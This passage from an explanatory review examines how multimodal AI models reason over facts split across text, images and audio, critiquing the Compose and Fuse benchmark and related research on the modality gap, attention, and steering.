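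The loss depends heavily on the task. On spatial questions with text options, the model fell from 88.3% with vision to 41.0% with audio, while people fell from 96.7% to 93.3%. On questions about the order and number of events, the model did better with audio (76.4%) than with vision (70.6%). Its trouble with sound is therefore specific to certain kinds of information.

Scores also depend on which modality supplies the question and which supplies the answer options. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 8.8 points higher when it matched a picture to one of four texts than when it matched a text to one of four pictures. Wang, Liu and colleagues attribute such differences to training data in which text is usually the output. But the second task also takes more work, because the model has to process four pictures instead of one, and people scored 3.8 points lower on it too.

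Comparing a model's answers to the same question in different formats can narrow down a fault without access to the model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro heard a didgeridoo and picked the right name from four text options, but picked the wrong picture when the options were images. The first answer makes it unlikely that the model failed to recognise the sound. An evaluator could next show it the four pictures and ask it to name each instrument. If it named them all correctly, the fault would most likely be in the step that matches the sound to the picture. Further questions to the model could not show whether the identities of the instrument it heard and the one pictured were both available at that step.

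## Why do models fail when facts are split across text, images and audio?

Many everyday questions require a model to combine facts from different modalities, such as a spoken remark and something in a photograph. *Compose and Fuse*, which Wang and colleagues published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, tests this ability with simple logic puzzles. The researchers also examined the attention of three models and altered it in one.

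### A logic puzzle in three modalities

Each item consists of facts, rules and a question with four options. A fact gives one attribute of one subject, such as "Erin is friendly". The rules, which are always text, connect attributes, as in "Friendly person is purple". From this fact and rule, the model can infer that Erin is purple. Wang and colleagues drew the subjects from lists of people, animals and fruits and the attributes from a list of 34, so general knowledge doesn't help.

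The facts are given in simple sentences, synthetic speech and labelled diagrams, so that errors would reflect problems with reasoning rather than unclear images or audio. The study tested four open models that accept all three modalities: Baichuan-Omni-1.5 and Qwen2.5-Omni (7 billion parameters each), MiniCPM-o 2.6 (8 billion) and Phi-4 Multimodal (5.6 billion). The prompt presents the facts in a random order of modalities, then the rules and the question, and asks the model to think step by step. Guessing would score 25%. Each condition has 1,000 items, so a difference of one or two percentage points could be chance.

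There are six ways of distributing the facts.

| Pattern | What the three modalities hold | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The same fact three times | "Erin is friendly" as text, speech and diagram. Friendly people are purple. |
| Alternative | Three different facts, each sufficient | Erin is friendly, purple and red. Any one of these makes a person clean. |
| Entailment | Three facts along a chain | Erin is bouncy, bright and friendly. Bouncy people are bright, bright people are friendly, friendly people are purple. |
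| Independence | One needed fact and two distractors | Erin is friendly (needed). Dan is sleepy. Erin is spiky. |
| Contradictory | Three facts that lead to different options | Erin is friendly, so purple. Erin is red, so clean. Erin is blue, so tasty. |
| Complementary | Three facts that are all needed | Erin is friendly, purple and red. Only a person with all three attributes is clean. |

A wrong option can match the conclusion a model would reach by confusing the facts. In the Independence example, another rule makes sleepy people curious, and "Erin is curious" is one of the options. A model that attributes Dan's sleepiness to Erin will choose it.

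### When extra modalities help and when they hurt

The next table gives accuracy averaged over the four models. For the first three patterns, the single-modality columns show accuracy on prompts with only one fact. For the last two, they show accuracy on prompts with all the facts in that modality.

| Pattern | Images only | Audio only | Text only | All three modalities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | 81.0% | 79.8% | 96.4% | 90.7% |
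| Alternative | 86.0% | 83.9% | 97.0% | 98.7% |
| Entailment | 86.0% | 84.9% | 96.0% | 77.9–83.2% |
| Independence | 65.3% | 74.7% | 94.5% | 70.3% |
| Complementary | 73.2% | 82.4% | 94.6% | 52.0% |

(The paper prints 91.0% for images only under Equivalence, but its four models' scores average 81.0%.)

Text is the best single modality in every row. Repeating a typed fact as speech and a diagram lowered average accuracy by 5.7 points, but nearly all of that drop came from Baichuan and Phi-4, which lost 11.1 and 12.5 points. Qwen and MiniCPM changed by less than a point. Wang and colleagues repeated this comparison on IsoBench, a benchmark that presents mathematical expressions, graphs and board positions as both text and images. The models averaged 66.2% with text, 58.7% with images and 63.6% with both. The researchers take this as a sign that their findings extend beyond synthetic puzzles,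 but IsoBench doesn't split facts between the two forms, so the result supports only the finding about repeated information.

In the Alternative pattern, adding modalities raised the score by 1.7 points over text alone. A model that misreads one fact has two more chances to reach the same answer.

Wang and colleagues attribute the losses under Entailment to difficulty with reasoning chains that cross modalities, but their own example doesn't need such a chain. The rules alone lead from "Erin is friendly" to "Erin is purple" in one step, and from "Erin is bouncy" in three, so each fact is sufficient by itself. Since the single-modality prompts contained only one fact, the comparison measures the effect of adding two true but unnecessary facts in other modalities. Measuring the effect of splitting a chain would also require prompts with the whole chain in one modality. *OMHBench* (2025), which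 balances multi-step questions over image, text and speech, reports particular weakness in speech. In *Compose and Fuse*, accuracy was almost the same whether the last fact in the chain was in the audio (77.9%) or the image (78.2%).

### Distractors and conflicts

With one needed fact and two distractors, the models averaged 94.5% accuracy when all three facts were text and 70.3% when each was in a different modality. Part of this drop is expected because the needed fact is often in a modality that the model handles less well. That alone would reduce accuracy to about 78.2%, the mean of the three single-modality scores. Mixing the modalities lowers accuracy by about 8 more points.

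This extra loss of accuracy is uneven. When the needed fact was in an image, moving the distractors to other modalities lowered Qwen's accuracy from 73.3% to 50.8% but raised Baichuan's from 60.2% to 74.3%, perhaps because Baichuan reads one fact in an image more easily than three.

In the Contradictory pattern, each of the three facts supports a different option, and the researchers counted which modality each model's answer followed. The table shows those choices alongside the models' accuracy in the Independence pattern, broken down by which modality contained the needed fact.

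| Model | Accuracy, needed fact in image / audio / text | Choice under conflict, image / audio / text |
|---|---|---|
| Baichuan | 74.3 / 53.5 / 74.9% | 49.0 / 14.9 / 33.7% |
| Qwen | 50.8 / 90.8 / 84.1% | 17.2 / 44.6 / 37.6% |
| MiniCPM | 66.8 / 78.2 / 91.0% | 22.6 / 27.2 / 49.0% |
| Phi-4 | 58.0 / 50.4 / 70.7% | 31.9 / 19.1 / 46.1% |

Wang and colleagues stress that these choices often don't match the models' strengths. All four models do best with text alone, yet Baichuan most often followed the image and Qwen the audio. But the choices closely match the models' accuracy in mixed prompts. The ranking of modalities is the same in both columns for Qwen, MiniCPM and Phi-4, and differs for Baichuan only where its accuracies for images and text are nearly tied. What the researchers call performance bias and preference bias may therefore both reflect how much information a model takes from each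 modality when all three are present.

This mix of preferences differs from the results in *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026), where text had the most influence in all ten models tested. The conflict questions in *Compose and Fuse* are slightly unfair, because three of the four options follow from the facts and there is no option for reporting that the evidence conflicts. In one published transcript, Qwen finds that both the audio and the diagram lead to valid options, then picks the audio's option because only one answer is allowed. Its response never mentions the typed fact.

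### Three facts that must be combined

The largest losses came in the Complementary pattern, where the model needs a fact from each modality.

| Model | Images only | Audio only | Text only | Split | Expected if split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan | 50.5% | 59.4% | 87.7% | 30.2% | 64% |
| Qwen | 87.5% | 98.8% | 98.8% | 49.9% | 95% |
| MiniCPM | 74.8% | 89.3% | 92.4% | 48.8% | 85% |
| Phi-4 | 80.0% | 82.2% | 99.6% | 79.1% | 87% |
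| Average | 73.2% | 82.4% | 94.6% | 52.0% | 83% |

The last column isn't in the paper. It estimates what each model would score if its only problem were misreading individual facts. Suppose a model answers correctly only when it reads all three facts, and its misreadings are independent. If its accuracy with three facts in images is $a_V$, it reads any one of them with probability $a_V^{1/3}$. With one fact in each modality, its accuracy would be

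$$a_V^{1/3}\,a_A^{1/3}\,a_T^{1/3} = (a_V\,a_A\,a_T)^{1/3}.$$

Baichuan, Qwen and MiniCPM fall 34 to 45 points short of this estimate. The assumptions are crude, but errors in them are unlikely to produce a gap that large. When the facts are in different modalities, these three models do worse than their difficulty with each modality on its own can explain. Wang and colleagues call this fusion bias.

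The wrong answers to the paper's test questions could show which modality a model missed. In the published example, "friendly" is in the diagram, "red" in the audio and "purple" in the text. The rules make a person soft if purple and red but not friendly, big if friendly and purple but not red, and scary if friendly and red but not purple. Each wrong option is the answer a model would reach if it missed one particular modality. Baichuan's 30.2% accuracy looks close to guessing, but a guessing model would spread its errors evenly, while a model that always missed the audio would always choose the option that fits the other two facts, here "big". The paper gives only accuracies, so its tables don't show which pattern Baichuan's errors follow. Counting how often it chose each wrong option would be an easy way to check without access to the model's internals.

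In the example, the correct rule is the only one without the word "not", so a model could learn to pick it without any facts. A blind test might expose this flaw. The shortcut would raise scores in every condition, so it can't explain why splitting the facts lowers them.

### Two proposed bottlenecks

Wang and colleagues infer two faults from these results. The first is a task-composition bottleneck, where models struggle to recognize facts and reason about them in a single pass, even though they can do each separately. The second is a fusion bottleneck, where models struggle to select, weigh and combine information from several modalities. Wang and colleagues conclude that integration, not perception, is the main barrier to multimodal reasoning.

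The evidence that the models perceive the facts well comes from a separate recognition test. The model receives the same three facts and chooses which of four statements appears among them. Qwen, Baichuan and MiniCPM were nearly perfect. But this test is easier than the recognition the puzzles require, because the correct option names the fact, the other options appear nowhere in the input, and the model needs to recognize only one of the three facts. In the published example, all four options are about Erin, so a model could pass by spotting the word "friendly", without noticing that Dan was the sleepy one.

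Other research also suggests that poor integration is only part of the problem. *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models* (2026) separates the accuracy lost to joint reasoning from that lost to recognizing each part as the number of parts grows, and finds that joint reasoning alone doesn't account for the failures. *Text-Centric Post-Training for Omni-Modal Reasoning* (2026) reports that training on text alone improved reasoning over sound and vision, so some of the weakness may lie in reasoning that doesn't depend on modality.

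The two bottlenecks are also hard to separate in these data. The rules are always text, so even when all the facts are in images, the model must combine two modalities. Average accuracy in that condition was only 65.3% for the Independence pattern. This looks like a composition fault because no facts were split between images and audio, but it could also reflect difficulty combining images with text.

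### What the attention probes found

To study the models' internal representations, Wang and colleagues used only the Independence pattern. They chose Baichuan, Qwen and MiniCPM because these models favoured different modalities when the inputs conflicted. They trained probes to predict each fact's modality and its relevance, which they call usefulness.

The probes received attention weights and no hidden states. Each layer of these models runs several attention calculations side by side, called heads. Suppose a fact takes up $N$ tokens and the model's response has $O$ tokens. In head $h$ of layer $\ell$, let $\alpha^{(\ell,h)}_{on}$ be the weight that response token $o$ gives to fact token $n$. The researchers averaged over both kinds of token:

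$$f_{\ell h} = \frac{1}{NO}\sum_{o=1}^{O}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\alpha^{(\ell,h)}_{on}.$$

This leaves one number for each head in each layer. A model with 28 layers of 28 heads would yield 784 numbers per fact, however long the fact or the response. The researchers then trained a logistic regression to classify the facts from these numbers. They used five-fold cross-validation, each time training on four fifths of the data and testing on the rest.

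The probe for usefulness was only moderately accurate in all three models. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models' attention doesn't reliably distinguish useful facts from distractors, and they link this to the task-composition bottleneck.

The averaging could produce that result by itself. Suppose a response has 200 tokens, and one attention head gives the needed fact a weight of 0.5 at the two tokens where the reasoning uses it and 0.01 everywhere else. The fact's average weight is about 0.015, compared with 0.01 for a distractor that gets 0.01 throughout. Averaging has reduced a fiftyfold difference at those two tokens to a factor of 1.5, which variation between items could easily hide.

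A second problem is that once the model has written "Erin is friendly" in its response, later tokens can attend to that copy. This doesn't count as attention to the original fact, so the needed fact may seem to get little attention because the model restated it. In the published transcript for this pattern, Qwen begins by restating the needed fact and mentions neither distractor. In that run, at least, the model must have distinguished the needed fact from the others. The information it used to do so could have been in the hidden states, in the value vectors that attention transfers, or in brief peaks of attention that are lost in the average.

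Each item has one useful fact and two distractors, so labelling everything a distractor would be right two thirds of the time. An AUC would therefore have been easier to interpret than the plotted accuracies.

The probe identified modality perfectly in all three models, but it could have done so from length alone. A diagram usually takes up many more tokens than a four-word sentence, and the probe's features are averages per token. If a head gives 10% of its attention to a 5-token sentence and 10% to a 100-token image, the averages are 0.02 and 0.001. Wang and colleagues knew that token counts can matter, since their preprint cites earlier research that links the dominance of text partly to redundant tokens in other modalities. A probe given only the number of tokens in each fact would be a useful control.

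A model can also misreport a fact's source even when a probe can read that source. In another transcript, the researchers asked Qwen to list the facts in the image, audio and text. The typed fact was "Dan is sleepy" and the spoken one was "Erin is spiky", which leaves "Erin is friendly" for the image. Qwen listed the spiky fact under the image, the sleepy one under the audio and the friendly one under the text, apparently getting all three sources wrong. It still answered the puzzle correctly, because the answer didn't depend on where any fact came from.

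For Qwen, the modality probe gave its largest weights to attention in the first four layers. Wang and colleagues infer that the model fuses modalities mainly in those layers. But the weights only show which features the probe relied on. If early layers are enough for a perfect score, the probe may learn to give later layers little weight, even if they carry the same information.

### Softening attention in the early layers

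The researchers then tested their inference by changing Qwen's attention. A temperature $T$ controls how sharply the softmax concentrates on the highest scores. If $s_j$ is the score of token $j$ before the softmax, its attention weight is

$$\alpha_j = \frac{\exp(s_j/T)}{\sum_m \exp(s_m/T)}.$$

The usual setting is $T=1$. Higher values spread attention more evenly and lower values concentrate it. Suppose there are only three tokens, one from each modality, and the text token scores 3, the audio token 1 and the image token 0.

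| Temperature | Text | Audio | Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 84.4% | 11.4% | 4.2% |
| 1.8 | 65.9% | 21.7% | 12.4% |

Wang and colleagues varied the temperature from 0.4 to 1.8 in groups of four layers. Raising it in the first four layers improved Qwen's accuracy, while changing it in the middle or late layers had little effect. They conclude that biased attention in the early layers prevents balanced use of the modalities.

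This intervention is stronger evidence than the probes, since arbitrary damage to early layers would more likely have lowered accuracy. But accuracy appears to rise only a few points from 75.2%. Qwen scores 95.5% when the same facts are all text, so most of the gap remains.

The experiment also doesn't show that better balance caused the improvement. A higher temperature softens attention to everything in the prompt, including the rules, the question and the instructions. It also may not balance the modalities, because each token's weight moves towards an equal share, so each modality's total moves towards its share of the tokens. If a text fact has 5 tokens that each score 2, and an image has 100 tokens that each score 0, raising $T$ from 1 to 1.8 reduces the text's share of the attention from 27% to 13%, which makes the balance worse.

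This suggests another explanation for Qwen's improvement. In mixed prompts, Qwen does worst when the needed fact is in an image, scoring 50.8%. Softer attention may have helped simply by giving images more weight, without correcting any general fault in fusion. Comparing accuracy before and after the change, separately for facts in text, images and audio, would test this. Repeating the experiment on Baichuan would also test it, since Baichuan already does well with images in mixed prompts.

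### Listing the facts before reasoning

The researchers' other remedy was two-step prompting. They first asked the model to list all the facts in the image, audio and text, then gave it the rules and the question, keeping the original inputs and the model's list in the prompt. Accuracy rose substantially in all three models. Wang and colleagues think this confirms the task-composition bottleneck, since the model does well when it can recognize first and reason afterwards. *Omni-Modal LLMs Know More Than They Say* (2026) also reports gains from having models perceive before they infer.

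However, the list also turns every fact into text, the modality in which these models reason best. In the second step, the model no longer has to combine a diagram with a recording, because its list contains both facts. Two-step prompting would therefore help whether the original fault was in task composition or in fusion. It also explicitly directs the model to each input and gives it more computation, because the model generates more tokens.

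Later studies have tested some of these explanations more closely. In *Seeing and Solving Are Not Enough for Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 1,077 questions about two values in a chart, such as their sum or difference. They checked whether a model could extract both values from the chart, solve the question when given the correct values, and answer directly from the image. The extraction test is stricter than the recognition test in *Compose and Fuse*, because the model had to extract all the information it needed for the question. Even so, 40–76% of the errors in direct answering were on questions where the same model had passed both the extraction and solving tests.

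The next table compares direct answering with two other procedures. In one, the model extracted the values in a first call and used them in a second call without the image. In the other, the model was told to find the relevant values first but write only the final answer.

| Model | Direct answer | Two calls | Told to find values first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 63.5% | 75.1% | 59.1% |
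| Molmo2-O-7B | 58.0% | 79.7% | 53.4% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 66.6% | 90.7% | 11.6% |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 61.6% | 82.1% | 53.9% |

InternVL's score of 11.6% mostly reflects replies in the wrong format, and MiniCPM's score rises to 62.7% under more lenient scoring. Qwen and Molmo made too few format errors to explain why they didn't improve. Telling a model to look for the values apparently does little unless the model also writes them down.

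Extra output alone doesn't seem to explain the benefit either. Wang, Xie and colleagues fine-tuned some copies of each model to write the two values before the answer, and others to write a meaningless placeholder. On the chart questions, Qwen2.5-VL scored 91.7% with the values and 85.8% with the placeholder, compared with 85.1% when trained to give only the answer. It also scored 85.1% when it wrote the correct values after the answer. The benefit therefore came from having the values available as text before answering. The placeholder is short, though, so this doesn't rule out a benefit from much longer reasoning.

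Once Qwen2.5-VL had the correct values as text, adding the image lowered its score only slightly, from 86.8% to 85.4%. When the researchers paired the correct image with wrong text values, accuracy fell to 45.7%. The second step in *Compose and Fuse* may likewise depend mostly on the model's list, even though the original diagram and recording are still available.

When models in the chart study answered directly, they had no room to write out their working, while the models in *Compose and Fuse* could reason at length before they answered. The chart results are therefore good evidence that writing down intermediate values helps. They are weaker evidence about why models that already write out their reasoning still fail when the facts are split, or whether their attention to different modalities causes these failures.

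### The model that lost almost nothing

In the Complementary pattern, Phi-4 scored 80.0% with all three facts in images and 79.1% with one fact in each modality, a difference well within chance. The other three models lost 20 to 38 points on the same comparison. Without Phi-4, the average for split facts would be 43% instead of 52%.

Phi-4 scored 59.7%, the lowest of the four models, when given one needed fact and two distractors in different modalities. It seems able to combine facts when all of them matter but struggles when it has to ignore some. This makes it the most useful comparison for the claim that early fusion causes the failures, but Wang and colleagues did not probe it or change its attention. Its design may be relevant because, according to the preprint of *Compose and Fuse*, it handles different modalities through separate sets of small added weights, while Qwen and MiniCPM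 do not.

In *C3PO*, Mukherjee, Negi and colleagues (2026) built a newer benchmark of split and conflicting evidence, on which the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 73% and people scored 89%. The researchers also measured how several open models divide their attention. Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-Omni divided it similarly, with about 87% going to text and formatting tokens and only 11–13% to audio and images. Yet in *Compose and Fuse*, Phi-4 scored 79.1% on complementary facts and Qwen scored 49.9%. The tasks differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the overall share of attention each modality receives doesn't determine whether a model can combine their facts. Probing both models' hidden states on the same complementary items could show whether Qwen loses one of the three facts before the answer or holds all three but fails to combine them.

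## Do models keep track of which modality information came from?

In *Compose and Fuse*, a probe of attention weights identified each fact's modality perfectly, but it may have relied only on the number of tokens. Hidden states offer more direct evidence. In many models, the vectors for images and text lie in separate regions, even when an image and a sentence have the same content. Researchers call this the modality gap. The gap makes a vector's source easy to detect, but it may not affect the model's answers.

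### The gap between images and their captions

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, first described the modality gap as a general phenomenon. Their main example was CLIP, which has one encoder for images and another for text. The image vectors lay in one region and the text vectors in another, even though training pulls each image's vector towards the vector of its caption and away from those of other captions.

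The simplest measure of the gap is the distance between the two mean vectors. For $n$ images with vectors $x_i$ and $n$ texts with vectors $y_i$,

$$\text{gap} = \left\| \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i \right\|.$$

Suppose each vector has only two numbers. A photograph of a cat is at (0, 1) and one of a dog at (0, −1), while the caption "a cat" is at (3, 1) and "a dog" at (3, −1). The mean of the photographs is (0, 0) and the mean of the captions is (3, 0), so the gap is 3. The cat photograph is 3 units from its own caption and about 3.6 from the dog caption, so picking the nearest caption always gives the right answer. But the cat photograph is only 2 units from the dog photograph, so a search through photographs and captions together would return the dog photograph before the correct caption.

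Moving both captions three units to the left would close the gap, but the first coordinate would then no longer show which vectors came from text. A gap of zero also doesn't guarantee good matching. If "a cat" were at (0, −1) and "a dog" at (0, 1), the means would coincide, but each photograph would be nearest to the wrong caption.

Results for CLIP-style models are similarly mixed. Liang and colleagues found that widening the gap could improve CLIP's performance on some tasks, and they doubted that closing it was desirable. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (2026) reports that shifting the text vectors has inconsistent effects on performance, but it considers the gap a flaw when robustness matters, for example to rewording. In *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026), the gap mostly shrank as the encoders grew, but performance didn't follow the same pattern.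 *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) describes training methods that reduced the gap and improved image classification. One of these methods also spreads the vectors more evenly, so the smaller gap may not be the cause of the improvement.

Researchers also disagree about the cause. Liang and colleagues found a gap in untrained models and argued that training preserves it. But in *Two Effects, One Trigger* (2024), Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues found that a gap emerged even when training started without one, and that only a few of the vectors' dimensions accounted for it.

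### Separation inside models that answer questions

CLIP compares a final image vector with a final text vector, while a chat model's decoder processes both modalities together at every layer. In *The Narrow Gate*, Serra, Ortu and colleagues (2024) measured the separation between image and text representations inside six such models. One of them, LLaVA-OneVision, adds an image encoder to an existing language model. Two others, Chameleon and Emu3, learned from images and text from the start and can generate both. The researchers used 10,000 captioned photographs to compute the cosine similarity between image and text hidden states, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles.

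In LLaVA-OneVision, the median similarity rose from 0.2 in the first layers to 0.5 in the last. In Emu3 it fell from 0.2 to 0, and in Chameleon it stayed below 0.10 throughout. When Serra and colleagues grouped the hidden states into clusters, every cluster in Chameleon and Emu3 contained a single modality, while LLaVA-OneVision's late layers had mixed clusters.

Chameleon and Emu3 turn images into tokens from a vocabulary that they share with text. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap No More*, claim to prove that this design removes the gap at every layer, and they cite both models as examples of it. Their proof assumes that the initial vectors for both kinds of token are random draws from one normal distribution, with variance $\sigma^2$ in each of $d$ dimensions. For vocabularies of $V_A$ and $V_B$ tokens, the expected squared distance between the means is

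$$d\,\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{V_A}+\frac{1}{V_B}\right),$$

which approaches zero as the vocabularies grow. But this describes a model before training, and training moves the vectors.

The next claim in the proof is that later layers can't reopen the gap. This step assumes that the mean of a layer's outputs equals the layer's output for the mean input, which is wrong for nonlinear layers. For example, the pairs (−1, 1) and (0, 0) both have a mean of 0, but after squaring, their means are 1 and 0. The proof therefore doesn't apply to trained models, and the measurements in *The Narrow Gate* contradict its conclusion for two of them.

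Li and colleagues tested their design only on DNA sequences and text. They added DNA tokens to the vocabulary of Qwen3-1.7B and compared it with three models that use a separate DNA encoder. Their model had a smaller gap and scored 99.3% on a disease identification test, compared with 88.4% for the best competitor. But they trained all of its parameters, while at least one competitor was tuned only through small added weights. When they froze the vectors of the DNA tokens, accuracy was 86.8%, slightly below two of the competitors. If those vectors began as random draws, this version came closest to the conditions of the proof, so the high score depended on training the vectors.

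### How image information reaches the answer

Attention can transfer information between tokens even when their hidden states lie far apart. In *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yadav and colleagues traced this transfer in four LLaVA models. They blocked chosen tokens from attending to others, a method called attention knockout, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer fell. Each test blocked attention in nine neighbouring layers, so the locations are approximate. The study used only questions that the models normally answered correctly.

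In the 40-layer LLaVA-1.5-13B, the last token took little information directly from the image on most types of question. Blocking the question's tokens from the image's tokens had a much larger effect, cutting the correct answer's probability by about 60% on average in the lowest layers and by about 21% around layer 10 for four of the six question types. The drop in the lowest layers came mostly from blocking parts of the image that the question did not mention, while the drop around layer 10 came mostly from blocking the objects it did mention. The last token then took information from the question's tokens in the middle layers.

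In the hallway example, information about the green coat's position would probably reach the last token through the question's text tokens, whose hidden states by then also hold information from the photograph. A probe that distinguishes image tokens from text tokens therefore doesn't show whether the model still records that "left" came from the photograph.

Serra and colleagues found that in Chameleon and Emu3, much of the image information instead passes through one token that marks the end of the image. The table shows scores on VQA-v2 and on a captioning test when text tokens could not attend to that token, or to any of the other image tokens.

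| Model | Test | Nothing blocked | End-of-image token blocked | Other image tokens blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | Questions | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Chameleon-7B | Captions | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| Emu3 | Questions | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Emu3 | Captions | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | Questions | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | Captions | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

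The researchers also replaced the end-of-image token's hidden state with the one from a photograph of a different animal. This made the new animal more probable than the original in about 90% of cases in Chameleon and 75% in Emu3, but had no effect in LLaVA-OneVision. So models can represent images and text almost completely separately and still use the image. LLaVA-OneVision scores higher, but it differs from the other two in too many ways to attribute their lower scores to this separation.

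When Serra and colleagues blocked the end-of-image token during further training, the model learned to pass image information through other tokens, and its normal scores stayed about the same.

In *Process then Retrieve*, Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) argue that models integrate images much later. In the 18-layer PaliGemma-3B, the image tokens' hidden states changed little from layer to layer until about layer 11. Copying these states from layers 2–4 into layers 15–17 hardly affected the output, while doing the same with the text tokens' states changed it drastically.

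This result fits early transfer just as well. If the text tokens already held the relevant image information by layer 15, replacing the image tokens' states there would make little difference. The text patch also overwrote the last token, so it was bound to have a large effect. Shanbhag and colleagues add that text tokens receive much more attention than image tokens, but their figures are averages per token. With 1,024 image tokens, an average weight of 0.0005 adds up to about half of all the attention.

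### Which modality wins a conflict

If the last token keeps a record of sources, conflicting inputs are a good place to look for it. In *Beyond Text-Dominance*, Yan, Cao and colleagues (2026) adapted material from XModBench into 1,000 questions where text, image and audio each support a different option. For instance, the text might describe a bird while the image shows a vehicle and the audio contains music. Eight of the ten models chose the image's option more than half the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose it in 72% of cases and the text's option in 7%. No model chose the audio's option in more than 21% of cases.

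Text had the most influence in *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark*, so the modality a model favours depends on the test. Yan and colleagues asked what each example was "mainly about", a question that may favour the image.

They then trained a probe at each layer to predict, from the last token's hidden state, which modality's option the model would choose. Accuracy was mostly close to chance (one third) in the first 30% of layers. It rose sharply between 40% and 70% of the way through the model, reaching about 90% in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, and declined in the last fifth of layers.

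The options were in random order, so the probe couldn't succeed just by reading the letter the model was about to output. The hidden state must have linked the favoured option to its source or contained some other clue to the choice, such as a sign that the recording was hard to recognise. Training a probe to identify the source of an option the model did not choose could distinguish between these explanations. The decline near the output is consistent with both, since the last layers only have to produce the letter.

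The same probes helped detect errors on other benchmarks. On POPE's questions about objects in photographs, the probes gave more weight to text when a model wrongly answered yes. The AUC for detecting these errors averaged 0.94 over three models, but was near 0.5 for probes at the first layer. On three tests involving audio, the AUC ranged from 0.72 to 0.89. These results show only a correlation between modality preference and such errors, though Yan and colleagues say that the preference causes them.

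### Steering a model towards one modality

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Steering Modality Preferences in Multi-modal LLMs*, tested whether changing a model's hidden states would change which source it follows when a text contradicts a photograph. They wrote 2,000 items with such contradictions. Every model they tested answered more than 95% of the questions correctly when given only the text or only the photograph, so an inability to read one source doesn't fully explain which one the models follow when the two conflict.

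The researchers gave each model the same items with two instructions, one to answer from the image and one to answer from the text. If $x_i^{t}$ and $x_i^{v}$ are the last token's hidden states under the text and image instructions, the direction towards text is

$$u = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(x_i^{t}-x_i^{v}\right).$$

This difference was largest and most consistent in layers 20–23. They rescaled $u$ and either added it to every token's hidden state at one layer or subtracted it to steer towards the image. The table shows the share of answers that followed the target modality.

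| Model | Target | Unchanged | Instruction | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Image | 15.3% | 32.3% | 48.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Image | 37.5% | 52.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Text | 35.4% | 37.7% | 63.6% |
| InternVL3-8B | Text | 20.9% | 31.6% | 42.8% |

The instruction column tests source tracking through behaviour, because a model can reliably follow the instruction only if it distinguishes information in the image from information in the text. Qwen2-VL gave the image's answer less than a third of the time when told to use the image. Steering with one fixed direction across many questions worked better than the instruction, so the model must distinguish the two sources in some way, though perhaps only by token position. In one published example, steering Qwen2.5-VL towards text increased its attention to the text tokens.

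Because the direction came from instructions, it may represent the model's response to an instruction rather than the cause of its usual preference. Steering also doesn't help with every task. On PhD, a benchmark with misleading text, steering Qwen2-VL towards the image raised accuracy on object questions from 8.0% to 51.5%, but accuracy stayed at 10.0% on attribute questions and fell from 6.0% to 5.0% on counting questions.

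### Can a decoder trained on text use everything it receives?

A model could represent the fact that information came from a recording and still not use the speaker's tone. Billa (2026), in *Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding*, argues that this happens because training teaches decoders to score text. In communication theory, a mismatched decoder applies a scoring rule designed for one kind of signal to another. Similarly, speech may vary in ways that the decoder never encountered in text and can't use.

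Billa's theorem concerns generalized mutual information (GMI), the amount of information that a decoder with a fixed scoring rule can extract. It limits the difference in GMI between text and another modality:

$$|\mathrm{GMI}_{\text{other}}-\mathrm{GMI}_{\text{text}}| \le \left(1+e^{LD}\right) L\,W.$$

$W$ is the average distance that the other modality's hidden states would have to move to match the distribution of text hidden states. $L$ is the most that a token's log-probability can change per unit of movement, and $D$ is the greatest distance between two hidden states. The theorem assumes that both modalities come with the same prompts and correct next tokens, and that $L$ and $D$ are finite. If the hidden states for speech are close to those for text, and small movements barely change the decoder's log-probabilities, then the decoder can extract about as much from speech as from text.

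The reverse doesn't follow, because a large distance allows a large loss but doesn't cause one. For the models that Billa tested, the limit is also too loose to be useful, because it exceeds the most information a token can carry. The smallest measured value of $LW$ was 13.4 nats, even before multiplying by the exponential factor, while a token from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry at most $\ln 32{,}000$, or about 10.4 nats.

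The paper's definition of GMI also can't give an amount of information, because the result can never be positive. This follows from Jensen's inequality, since the definition compares the decoder's score for the actual hidden state with its scores for other hidden states that have the same correct token. Choosing the other states without regard to the correct token would fix this, and much the same proof seems to work.

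The argument therefore depends on Billa's experiments with two speech models and three vision models. The table shows how accurately probes predict three properties of speech from the vectors entering the decoder and from the decoder's last layer.

| Model | Words | Speaker | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultravox | 27.9 → 53.5% | 60.5 → 55.6% | 62.1 → 55.7% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 24.2 → 47.1% | 96.1 → 58.9% | 87.4 → 87.7% |

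The decoders made words much easier for the probes to identify and speakers harder to identify. At the last layer, the probes could still tell which of 40 speakers was talking in more than half of the recordings. In the vision models, information about objects remained as easy to read or became slightly easier, so the pattern applies mainly to speech.

Billa claims that $LW$ ranks the models by how much information they lose, but the results for speakers contradict this. $LW$ was 162 for Ultravox and 19.1 for Qwen2-Audio, yet the probe lost 8% of its accuracy in Ultravox and 39% in Qwen2-Audio.

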